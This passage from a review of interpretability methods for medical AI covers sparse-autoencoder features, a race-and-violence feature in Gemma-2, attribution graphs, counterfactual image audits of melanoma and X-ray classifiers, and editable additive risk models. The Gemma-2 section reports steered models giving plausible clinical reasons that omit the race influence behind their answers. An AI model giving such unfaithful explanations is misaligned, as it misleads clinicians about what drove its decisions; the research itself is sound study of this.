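| R² of the reconstruction | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Best AUROC for recognising anatomy from the features | about 0.82 | about 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Readability score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It reached 0.915 for the random network, although that network's features were of little use for recognising anatomy. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the features mean anything.

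Ten features gave an AUROC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of the 0.907 that BiomedParse's original activations gave. The percentage makes the result look a little better than it is, since random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would already recover 55%.

To score a feature's readability, the team took the ten images that activated it most and checked whether they showed the same organs, and whether only a few of 121 organ labels accounted for them. Even a feature that responded only to scanner noise would score badly, because noise can appear in a scan of any organ. The dataset also excluded scans with disease, so the scores do not show whether the features can separate a disease from the shortcuts a model might use to detect it.

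Wesp and colleagues then had the vision-language model MedGemma name the 100 highest-scoring features of each network, and no clinician checked the names. A separate copy of MedGemma picked the right name from five options for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance for each network.

For chest X-rays, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, compared features with clinical labels instead of organs. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the last layer of MedCLIP, which has 512 units. For each feature, they correlated its activation with the 14 labels of CheXpert and calculated how widely the correlation was spread:

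H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is label j's share of the feature's total correlation, ignoring signs. H is 0 for a feature tied to one label and 3.81 for one tied equally to all 14. The average was 2.25 for the autoencoder and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own units, so the improvement was small.

The difference was clearer in the naming test. Names from MedGemma distinguished activating images from others with more than 70% accuracy for 21 of the autoencoder's features and two of MedCLIP's units. The autoencoder had 16 times as many candidates, which may explain part of the gap, but its overall distribution of scores was also better. One of the 21 features has a name that combines severe pneumothorax with multiple lines or tubes, so it may be a merged feature of the kind described above. If so, ablating it to remove the influence of drains would probably also remove evidence of pneumothorax.

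Dasdelen and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in a patient's blood cells and used these counts to distinguish four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia from each other and from healthy donors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.832, similar to that of a deep network. Human experts then examined the 50 features most typical of each of two subtypes. They recognised 32 as specific to one subtype but only 10 as specific to the other. The unrecognised features could be signs that nobody has described, or traces of how laboratories prepared the samples.

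In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) named features after structures that pathologists had outlined in biopsies. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then trained it further to predict where three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. This linked 69 features to named structures. The cribriform features located such glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849.

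The team also tested whether the grading network used the named features. Removing those for a given Gleason pattern eliminated between 49% and 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern. Each removal had a larger effect than 20 removals of random features with similar activity, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the lost predictions. At the lower end, about half the predictions survived, which means the unnamed features carried enough information to support them.

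In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for artefacts instead of disease. They had two versions of the same prostate samples, which the laboratory had prepared or scanned differently. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the versions using the sparse features, then set the features it weighted most heavily to zero before training a model to predict relapse. This improved performance on images from other sources. However, the best number of features to remove depended on where the test images came from, and the artefacts and the signs of relapse were only partly separate.

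Several of these studies depend on someone's judgement of what a feature means. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) proposes a more objective standard for pathology, which compares each unit with cell types identified by gene expression in the same tissue.

### A race feature in a clinical language model

In language models, a feature can expose an association that nobody would write down. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, an open language model from Google. The study used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model.

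They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict from these values whether a patient had reported being Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most heavily weighted feature represented references to African American identity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

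The feature fired on "Black" and "African American", as its label suggested. It also fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But some of its strongest activations were on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

To test whether the feature affected the output, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race, answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. The researchers then raised the race feature r:

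z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α z_max

z_max is the largest activation of any feature on that input. They chose α using 100 other accounts, aiming to get many "yes" answers without making the text incoherent.

| Change after steering | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers, Black feature | +51 percentage points | +80 percentage points |
| "Yes" answers, white feature | −1 point | +9 points |
| Outputs stating that the patient was Black, Black feature | 100% | 78% |

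Choosing α in this way favours a large effect, but the white feature still had almost none. More seriously, the Black feature also responds to violence. Steering may have added some of that association directly, so the experiment probably did not change race alone. Either way, the model represented race and violence closely enough for one feature to respond to both.

The written explanations did not reveal this. The researchers searched them for terms such as "Black", "African" and "racial" and found none, even though the models had just stated the patient's race as instructed. In one example, the smaller model first answered that nothing in the account suggested a risk. After steering, it answered "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. These reasons would look acceptable to a doctor, but they omit the effect of the steering. Steering is artificial, and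 a model might describe its reasons more faithfully in ordinary use. Still, the result means that clinicians cannot treat a model's failure to mention race as evidence that race played no part in its answer.

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by ablating the feature. They asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. For comparison, they also added an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

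| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases, but it had much less effect on more realistic tasks. For those tasks, the models read an account of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a scenario and decided whether to give pain medication. The researchers ran each case twice, changing only the stated race, and compared the log-odds of answering "yes".

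All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial difference. The largest was 0.51, for fibroids in the larger model, enough to move a probability from 50% to 62%. Ablating every feature related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, reduced this gap by only 0.05 and the gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03. It made no difference to the other three. Ablating race features in five layers at once did not help either. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

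A likely reason is that the models spread information about race over many features, some of which also carry clinical meaning. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) reports something similar in three other language models, using individual units instead of sparse features. The data included sentences from clinical notes that mentioned race directly or hinted at it, for example by saying that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Reversing the units most associated with race changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. Finding a race feature therefore helps detect a problem, but removing the feature may not fix it.

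### Following the steps to an answer

Written reasoning can omit what drove an answer, so researchers have tried to trace the steps inside the model. An attribution graph is a diagram of features in different layers, with arrows showing how strongly each contributes to the next. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model. They replaced some of its layers with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features, and added "error nodes" for what the substitute did not reproduce.

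One graph concerns a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi, a radiology resident, describes how the graph leads from features for the pregnancy and symptoms to one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then to features for its other signs, including visual problems. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed that feature, features for a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder replaced it, and the model's choice changed to decreased appetite.

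The suppression took place in the original model, so it is better evidence than the graph, which describes only the substitute model. Lindsey's team treats its graphs as hypotheses for this reason. The team got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples are successes. A hospital could not rely on getting a usable graph for a particular patient.

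### From a blood test to a simpler classifier

Features can also suggest biology that researchers had overlooked. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades processes fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades' representations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had it.

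Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment, but not which of these the classifier used. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and used gradients to calculate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

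The team then built a much simpler model to test this idea. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 variables that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression used these 11 to predict the disease. They repeated the procedure with other kinds of variable and tested each model on 25 people from an independent cohort:

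| Variables | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap widely, so these data do not show that fragment length works better than methylation. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it does not detect brain disease in general. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

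This use of a sparse autoencoder is less risky than using one to approve a model, because the simpler classifier is judged by its performance on new patients, whether or not the nine features describe Pleiades correctly. If larger studies confirm the result, doctors would also have a test whose inputs they could read directly.

The Alzheimer's study also shows why several features may share one meaning. Pleiades arranges fragment lengths along a U-shaped curve, which no single direction can represent. Clinical language models seem to contain similar curves. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) found that one model's representation of age jumped between 17 and 18, and that late stages of some diseases lay closer to the healthy state than earlier stages. They based much of this on two-dimensional plots, which can distort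 distances. But if the curves are real, steering along one direction to make a patient "older" may produce a representation that no real patient would.

### Missing features, wrong names and simple alternatives

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations very well and still leave out a rare shortcut, because omitting an artefact that appears in one scan in a thousand has almost no effect on R². O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that a linear equation can predict much of the reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains features the autoencoder never learned. They trained autoencoders for Gemma-2 only on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose ones. However, the training text came mainly from exams, so these autoencoders may still lack features for the abbreviations and social details in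 hospital notes.

Both O'Neill's and Zafeiriou's teams cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different dictionaries of features. Groups of features may be more stable. When Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their training, five of their six maps of prostate structures kept their accuracy. A developer who finds a suspicious feature should probably check whether a second autoencoder learns it too.

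A feature's label can be misleading when the model processes text from another field. In the public catalogue that Ahsan and Wallace used, one Gemma-2 feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it often fired on heart valve replacements. Another feature, labelled as relating to highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" and on access to blood vessels. Someone searching the catalogue for heart surgery would have missed both. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model relabel the features using clinical text, which gave more relevant descriptions.

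Simple alternatives can also do nearly as well. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan studied why MedGemma sometimes changes its answer about an X-ray when the user rewords the question. They traced part of the problem to one feature that responds to formal phrasing. "Is there radiographic evidence" of a condition activated it strongly, while "Any evidence" of it "here?" did not. In 158 cases where the answer had changed, removing the feature's effect closed 45% of the gap between "yes" and "no" on average and restored the original answer in 23. The team then compared two remedies on a larger set of questions, switching the feature off or rewriting every question to a fixed template:

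| | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off random features had no effect, so the feature seems to matter. But the template achieved two thirds of the improvement with half the loss of accuracy, and it can be used without access to the model's internals. The feature's advantages are that it explains part of the failure and that switching it off also made the answers depend slightly more on the image.

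An autoencoder learns to reproduce all of a layer's activations, including information that the model never uses, so a readable feature, like a successful probe, still needs an ablation test to show whether it affects the model's output.

Even a feature that passes this test may not correspond to a cause in the patient. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and matched about half of them to known biology. Ablating 50 well-understood features typically disrupted predictions for related genes more than twice as much as predictions for other genes, so the model did use them. Kendiukhov then used data from experiments that suppressed transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which factor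 controls which genes, suppressing a factor should have specifically affected the features for its targets. This happened for only 3 of 48 factors, which indicates that the model had mostly learned which genes tend to be active together.

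## Altered images that show what would change a prediction

A counterfactual image is a real scan or photograph altered just enough to change a model's prediction. If a mole has to become darker before a classifier labels it melanoma, the classifier depends on darkness. Clinicians can see these changes to the image, whereas ablation and steering change the model's activations, which clinicians never see.

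In the invented pneumothorax network, the untreated patient had a score of 0.27. Raising it to 0.73 requires adding 2 to the weighted sum. Drawing a chest drain on the X-ray is enough to do this, whereas the evidence for a lung edge would have to triple. An editing program that keeps its changes small will therefore probably draw the drain, and a radiologist who sees it appear will recognise the shortcut. An attribution map of the original X-ray could not reveal this.

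### How a generator makes the edit

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), adapted an earlier method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, to photographs of skin lesions. It trains a network called a generator, G, alongside a finished classifier, f, whose weights stay fixed. The generator receives an image x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). It returns an edited image G(x, c). Training minimises the average of

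L = λ₁ L_real + λ₂ L_close + λ₃ L_pred

over many images and targets, where

L_real = −D(G(x, c))

L_close = ‖x − G(x, c₀)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), c₀)‖₁

L_pred = KL(t_c ‖ f(G(x, c)))

L_pred measures how far the classifier's output is from t_c, the middle of the target range. For a target of 0.95, L_pred is 1.06 when the output is 0.27 and zero when the output is 0.95. Without this term, the generator could return the original image.

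L_close keeps the edited image recognisable as the same lesion. Without this term, the generator could replace a harmless mole with an unrelated melanoma. The range c₀ already contains the classifier's output for x, so requesting c₀ should leave x unchanged. Editing x towards c and then back to c₀ should also restore the original. The double bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images.

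L_real depends on a third network, the discriminator D, which learns to give high values to real photographs and low values to generated ones. Without D, the generator could change the prediction by adding faint noise that a doctor could not interpret.

The weights λ balance these aims. The earlier method set λ₂ to 100. DeGrave and colleagues set the other two weights to 1 and lowered λ₂ step by step to 3, until they judged by eye that a person could see the differences. A different value would have produced larger or smaller edits.

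### An audit of five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave's team used these images to find out what five existing classifiers had learned. Developers of some other well-known systems declined to release theirs.

| Classifier | Origin | Frequent differences in the surrounding skin or the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a 2017 academic network whose developers reported dermatologist-level performance | Pink tint, small visible vessels, brown spots, redness |
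| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has European approval | Skin grooves, hair, pink tint |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Skin grooves, pink tint, net-like skin pattern, small visible vessels, brown spots |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Blurriness, pink tint, brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Pink tint, redness, hair, darker skin |

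The last column lists the relevant entries among each classifier's ten most frequent differences on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The study used 20,260 of these from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Both sets showed only melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them. No classifier performed satisfactorily on a third set of 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which none of them could have trained on.

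Each classifier needed one generator for each of the two larger collections, and training each one took between a week and a month. For every original photograph, the generator made a "benign" version with a target output of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions, so any change the generator made to every image would appear in both and cancel out.

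The team kept a photograph only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and had no obvious visual flaws. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and the team used 100 dermoscopic ones. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they noticed and noted which image showed more of it.

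For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist wrote these descriptions in their own words. The team grouped the answers into a list for the remaining pairs, but still allowed new entries. Unlike SemanticLens, which needs its list of concepts in advance, this audit let the doctors name an attribute after seeing it change, so it could reveal attributes that nobody had thought to test.

### What the classifiers used

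Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, which agrees with medical practice, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. All five classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion. Three responded to an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines that dermatologists look for. The blue-white veil appeared more often for SIIM-ISIC than for the other classifiers.

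The surrounding skin also affected predictions, but the effects varied between classifiers. Brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict "malignant" and others more likely to predict "benign". Hair usually shifted predictions towards benign in dermoscopic images but could shift them towards malignant in ordinary photographs. A pink tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant.

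Some of these attributes may not be shortcuts. Brown spots can indicate sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes a revised account of the audit, cites a later study in which melanomas had sun damage around them more often than benign moles did. The pink tint is harder to justify as a medical sign. It often covered the whole image evenly, and in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave attributes it to lighting or colour balance.

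Colour is also easy to change without a generator, so the team used it to check the method. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and recorded each classifier's output. The effect was in the direction the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, enough to reverse many borderline predictions. The check confirmed the effect of colour, but the team had no reliable way to add or remove most other attributes, such as a pigment network, in isolation.

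How often an attribute appeared is only a rough guide to its importance, because frequency also depends on how many lesions the attribute could apply to, how easily the generator draws it and how readily a dermatologist notices it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect but not on how often the attribute appeared.

The doctors also generally agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, even though other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier can respond to changes much as doctors do and still make more mistakes than classifiers that agree with doctors less.

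For comparison, the team made attribution maps for SIIM-ISIC with three methods, including Grad-CAM. The maps showed only that the model might focus on the lesion, not which of the lesion's properties mattered.

### Explaining individual errors

DeGrave and colleagues also used the images to examine particular mistakes. In one case, Scanoma had labelled a benign lesion malignant. The version altered to be classified as benign had lighter pigment and a less atypical network. The dermatologists on the team were also worried by the original's darker pigment and more atypical network and would have taken a biopsy, so a careful doctor could have made the same error.

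Dark pigment contributed to another, less reasonable false alarm by Scanoma, as did the lack of a prominent net-like pattern in the skin around the lesion. Dermatologists do not use the lack of this pattern to recognise melanoma.

ModelDerm missed a melanoma but correctly classified an altered version of the image, in which the lesion was lighter and redder and the skin had less hair. Doctors would not normally expect a lighter lesion to be more dangerous. The 2023 account suggested that the redness resembled a different, premalignant condition. The thesis drops that comparison and says only that the redness does not match the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas. It also adds a more sensible factor, that the original may have had too few colours. The two accounts explain the same pair of images somewhat differently, but their main point is the same, that ModelDerm wrongly treated lighter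 pigment as a sign of melanoma.

### Adding one finding to an X-ray

The dermatology generators start from a prediction and search for an image edit that would change it. A researcher can also start from a named finding, add it to an image and measure how all of a classifier's outputs change. If adding fluid around the lungs raises the score for a hernia, the classifier may be treating the fluid as evidence of a hernia. This experiment can test only findings that someone has chosen, but the same edited images work for any number of classifiers, without training a new generator for each.

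Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built an editor for this purpose by combining two existing models, RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, and a general image-to-image program that can start from a real image. The program adds noise to the original X-ray, then removes it guided by a phrase such as "left upper lobe mass". Adding less noise preserves more of the patient's anatomy but leaves less room for the edit. The combination needed no further training.

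To check the edits, the team took 100 X-rays with no reported findings and added eight conditions to each, one at a time. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 resulting images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two.

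The readers also found conditions that nobody had requested. They saw an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in 92% of the images with added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for every other condition, including hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then tested four published classifiers. They converted each finding's score to a percentile of the classifier's scores for the whole collection and measured how far it rose after an edit. In all four classifiers, percentiles rose for findings that the team had not added. In ElixrB, a foundation model from Google, the percentiles for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points. Ark+, another foundation model, had the smallest of these unintended rises overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its percentiles for all the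 other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these responses may have been correct, since a higher cardiomegaly score is not an error if the editor enlarged the heart while adding a mass. This does not explain why the hernia score also rose, because the editor seldom added a hernia unprompted. But percentiles can exaggerate the effect. Few patients have a hernia, so most hernia scores are probably close to zero, and a tiny increase can move an image past thousands of others. The comparison was also between edited images and untouched originals, so a classifier that responded to faint traces of the editing process would have produced a similar result.

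### Training on edited images

The team then used edited images to correct the problem. They generated 10,000 healthy X-rays with RoentGen, added each condition to them with RoentMod, and trained a new classifier on 136,000 of these synthetic images together with real X-rays from 20,000 patients in NIH-CXR14. Training on images that differ mainly in one finding makes the classifier less likely to use that finding as evidence for the others.

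The unrequested findings made labelling difficult, so the team labelled the images with the rates that the readers had observed. An image with added oedema, for instance, had a label of about 0.92 for cardiomegaly instead of 0 or 1.

The table compares the AUROC of an existing classifier trained only on real NIH-CXR14 images with that of the new one:

| Finding | NIH-CXR14 | PadChest | CheXpert |
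|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 | No labels |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

Neither classifier had trained on PadChest or CheXpert, and most of the gains on those datasets were small. The team used a published model as the older classifier instead of retraining it on the same patients without the edited images, so other differences in training may explain part of the improvement. Ark+, which had trained on far more real X-rays, did better than the new classifier on five of the six findings in PadChest.

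The new classifier responded much less to off-target findings, although adding a mass still raised its pneumonia score too far. It also tended to underestimate a second condition when one was already present, a shortcut it learned because each training edit requested only one condition. This matters because many hospital patients have several conditions at once. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding more than one condition to an image or recalibrating the classifier. They measured the reduction in off-target responses with the same editor that had produced the training images, so an independent editor would provide a stronger test.

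### Errors that come from the generator

A counterfactual image can mislead if the generator changes something that the classifier does not use. The original version of Progressive Exaggeration had this fault because its discriminator compared each edited image only with real images that had received the same prediction. If most X-rays classified as pneumothorax contain drains, the generator learns to add drains, even when the classifier does not use them. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare edited images with all real images.

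They tested the new discriminator with a red dot. They trained a melanoma classifier on photographs without the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it. Then they added the dot to every melanoma in the images used to train two generators. The generator with the old discriminator altered the dot as well as the lesion, while the one with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged.

Even the improved generators could combine attributes with different causes. In some malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC, all the skin around the lesion was darker. This could mean that the classifier gives higher scores to patients with dark skin, or that it responds to dim lighting. DeGrave tried to separate the two by darkening photographs in three ways, but the results depended on the method. Either explanation could lead to worse predictions for patients with dark skin, since camera makers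 have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin.

For X-ray editors, the training data are a likely source of unrequested changes. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, point out that editors guided by text learn broad statistical associations between descriptions and images. RoentGen learned from one hospital's archive, where sick patients often had several conditions, which may be why RoentMod enlarged so many hearts. Xing and colleagues instead give their generator separate inputs for the X-ray view, sex, age and fluid around the lungs, so that a user can change one and hold the others fixed. They used three tests that can be applied to any editor:

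- **Composition:** a request for no change should return the same image.
- **Reversibility:** making a change and then undoing it should restore the original.
- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should detect the requested change and no others.

When the generator changed the view, the edit succeeded in 99.6% of cases, but a separate classifier recovered the patient's original fluid status in only 72.6%. The classifier's own errors may account for some of that loss.

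Another remedy is to restrict the edit to one area. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, combine the original image x and the generator's proposal y with a learned mask A:

x′ = (1 − A)x + Ay

Where A is 0, the edited image keeps the original pixel. In 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings, 97.4% of the images showed the requested change, and 93.5% also had no unintended changes and passed quality checks. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image examined 240 requests and accepted 93.3%. They accepted 91.7% for a simpler version that used a mask only at the end, so copying the original pixels probably accounts for much of the success. A mask cannot help with changes that affect the whole image, such as age or view.

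Visual checks of realism are weaker than they seem. Cooke's readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* reports that radiologists in a blinded study detected few synthetic images when they viewed them one at a time. An image can therefore look real to a radiologist and still contain traces that affect a classifier.

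A generator may also be unable to draw a feature that the classifier relies on. DeGrave suspects that his generators rarely changed the size of a lesion, because similar networks struggle with large changes of shape. They also had little chance to reveal whether a classifier relied on sutures or plasters, because few of the photographs contained them. An attribute's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores it.

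The generator may sometimes draw the feature the classifier uses without anyone recognising it. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and researchers have explained only part of how they do it. If a melanoma classifier used a pattern like that, the counterfactual images might show it in every pair, and the dermatologists would still have been unable to name it.

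## Models built so that clinicians can read and correct them

Post-hoc methods analyze a finished model and sometimes uncover features that nobody can name. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting the model before training so that it must compute its prediction from quantities clinicians can read. Clinicians can then correct specific things, such as the effect the model assigns to one variable or a finding it has misidentified.

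### Additive models and the asthma case

An additive model draws one curve for each variable and adds up their heights:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The curve fⱼ gives the contribution of variable j at the patient's value xⱼ, and β₀ is a constant. The function σ converts the sum to a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The data covered 46 variables for 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. In their model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the sum and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the constant were −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and everything else contributed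 zero, a patient with both would have a sum of about −0.85 and a risk of about 30%.

A clinician can view each curve as a graph and compare it with medical knowledge. The model also had ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, and the team displayed these terms as heat maps.

The graph for asthma showed that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could therefore have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

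Researchers had found this pattern in the 1990s, when a program that learned simple rules from similar data produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. They also had a neural network that was more accurate than logistic regression, and they assumed it had learned the same thing. They could correct it for asthma, for example by removing that variable, but they could not tell what else it had learned, so they judged it too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. Their caution was justified, because in the additive model's graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

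The graph showed the pattern, but only people familiar with the hospital's practice could explain its cause. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on the model's purpose. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the same model was good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under usual care, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

### Redrawing a curve

The simplest repair is to set the asthma curve to zero. A developer can also redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such changes without writing code. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily. For a steady rise, the program finds the rising curve that differs least from the original, giving more weight to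 values that many patients have. After an edit, it recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a subgroup such as women. It also records every edit so that users can undo it.

A physician on the team used the program to edit a model that predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its risk curve dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The dip might have made feverish children look healthier than they were, and the physician flattened it.

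The risk fluctuated as breathing became faster. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately fast breathing rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore chose a rising curve that kept the plateau.

Wang and colleagues also edited Caruana's pneumonia model. Its predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, so they raised it to the level predicted for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. The model now wrongly predicted death for two more survivors, which lowered its accuracy by 0.0004. The edit mostly affected women, who live longer on average. The team also set the asthma curve to zero, but gave no accuracy figure for that edit. All 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the accuracy figure does not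 show how the edited model performs on new patients.

Accuracy on stored data is a poor test of clinicians' edits. It barely changes when an edit affects few patients, and it can fall after a good one. In the records, patients with asthma tended to survive, so a model edited to stop predicting this will probably score slightly worse, although it is safer for deciding whom to admit. The justification for the edit has to come from medical knowledge and, ideally, from following patients after the hospital starts using the edited model.

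This makes the editor's judgement very important. One of seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues note that the right edit depends on which error does more harm. The physician they worked with accepted more false alarms for sepsis but might edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the opposite direction.

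Setting the asthma curve to zero may also fix only part of the problem. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma, and their curves may already reflect some of the same treatment effect. If a developer deletes the asthma variable and retrains the model, those curves can reflect even more of it.

### Predicting findings before the diagnosis

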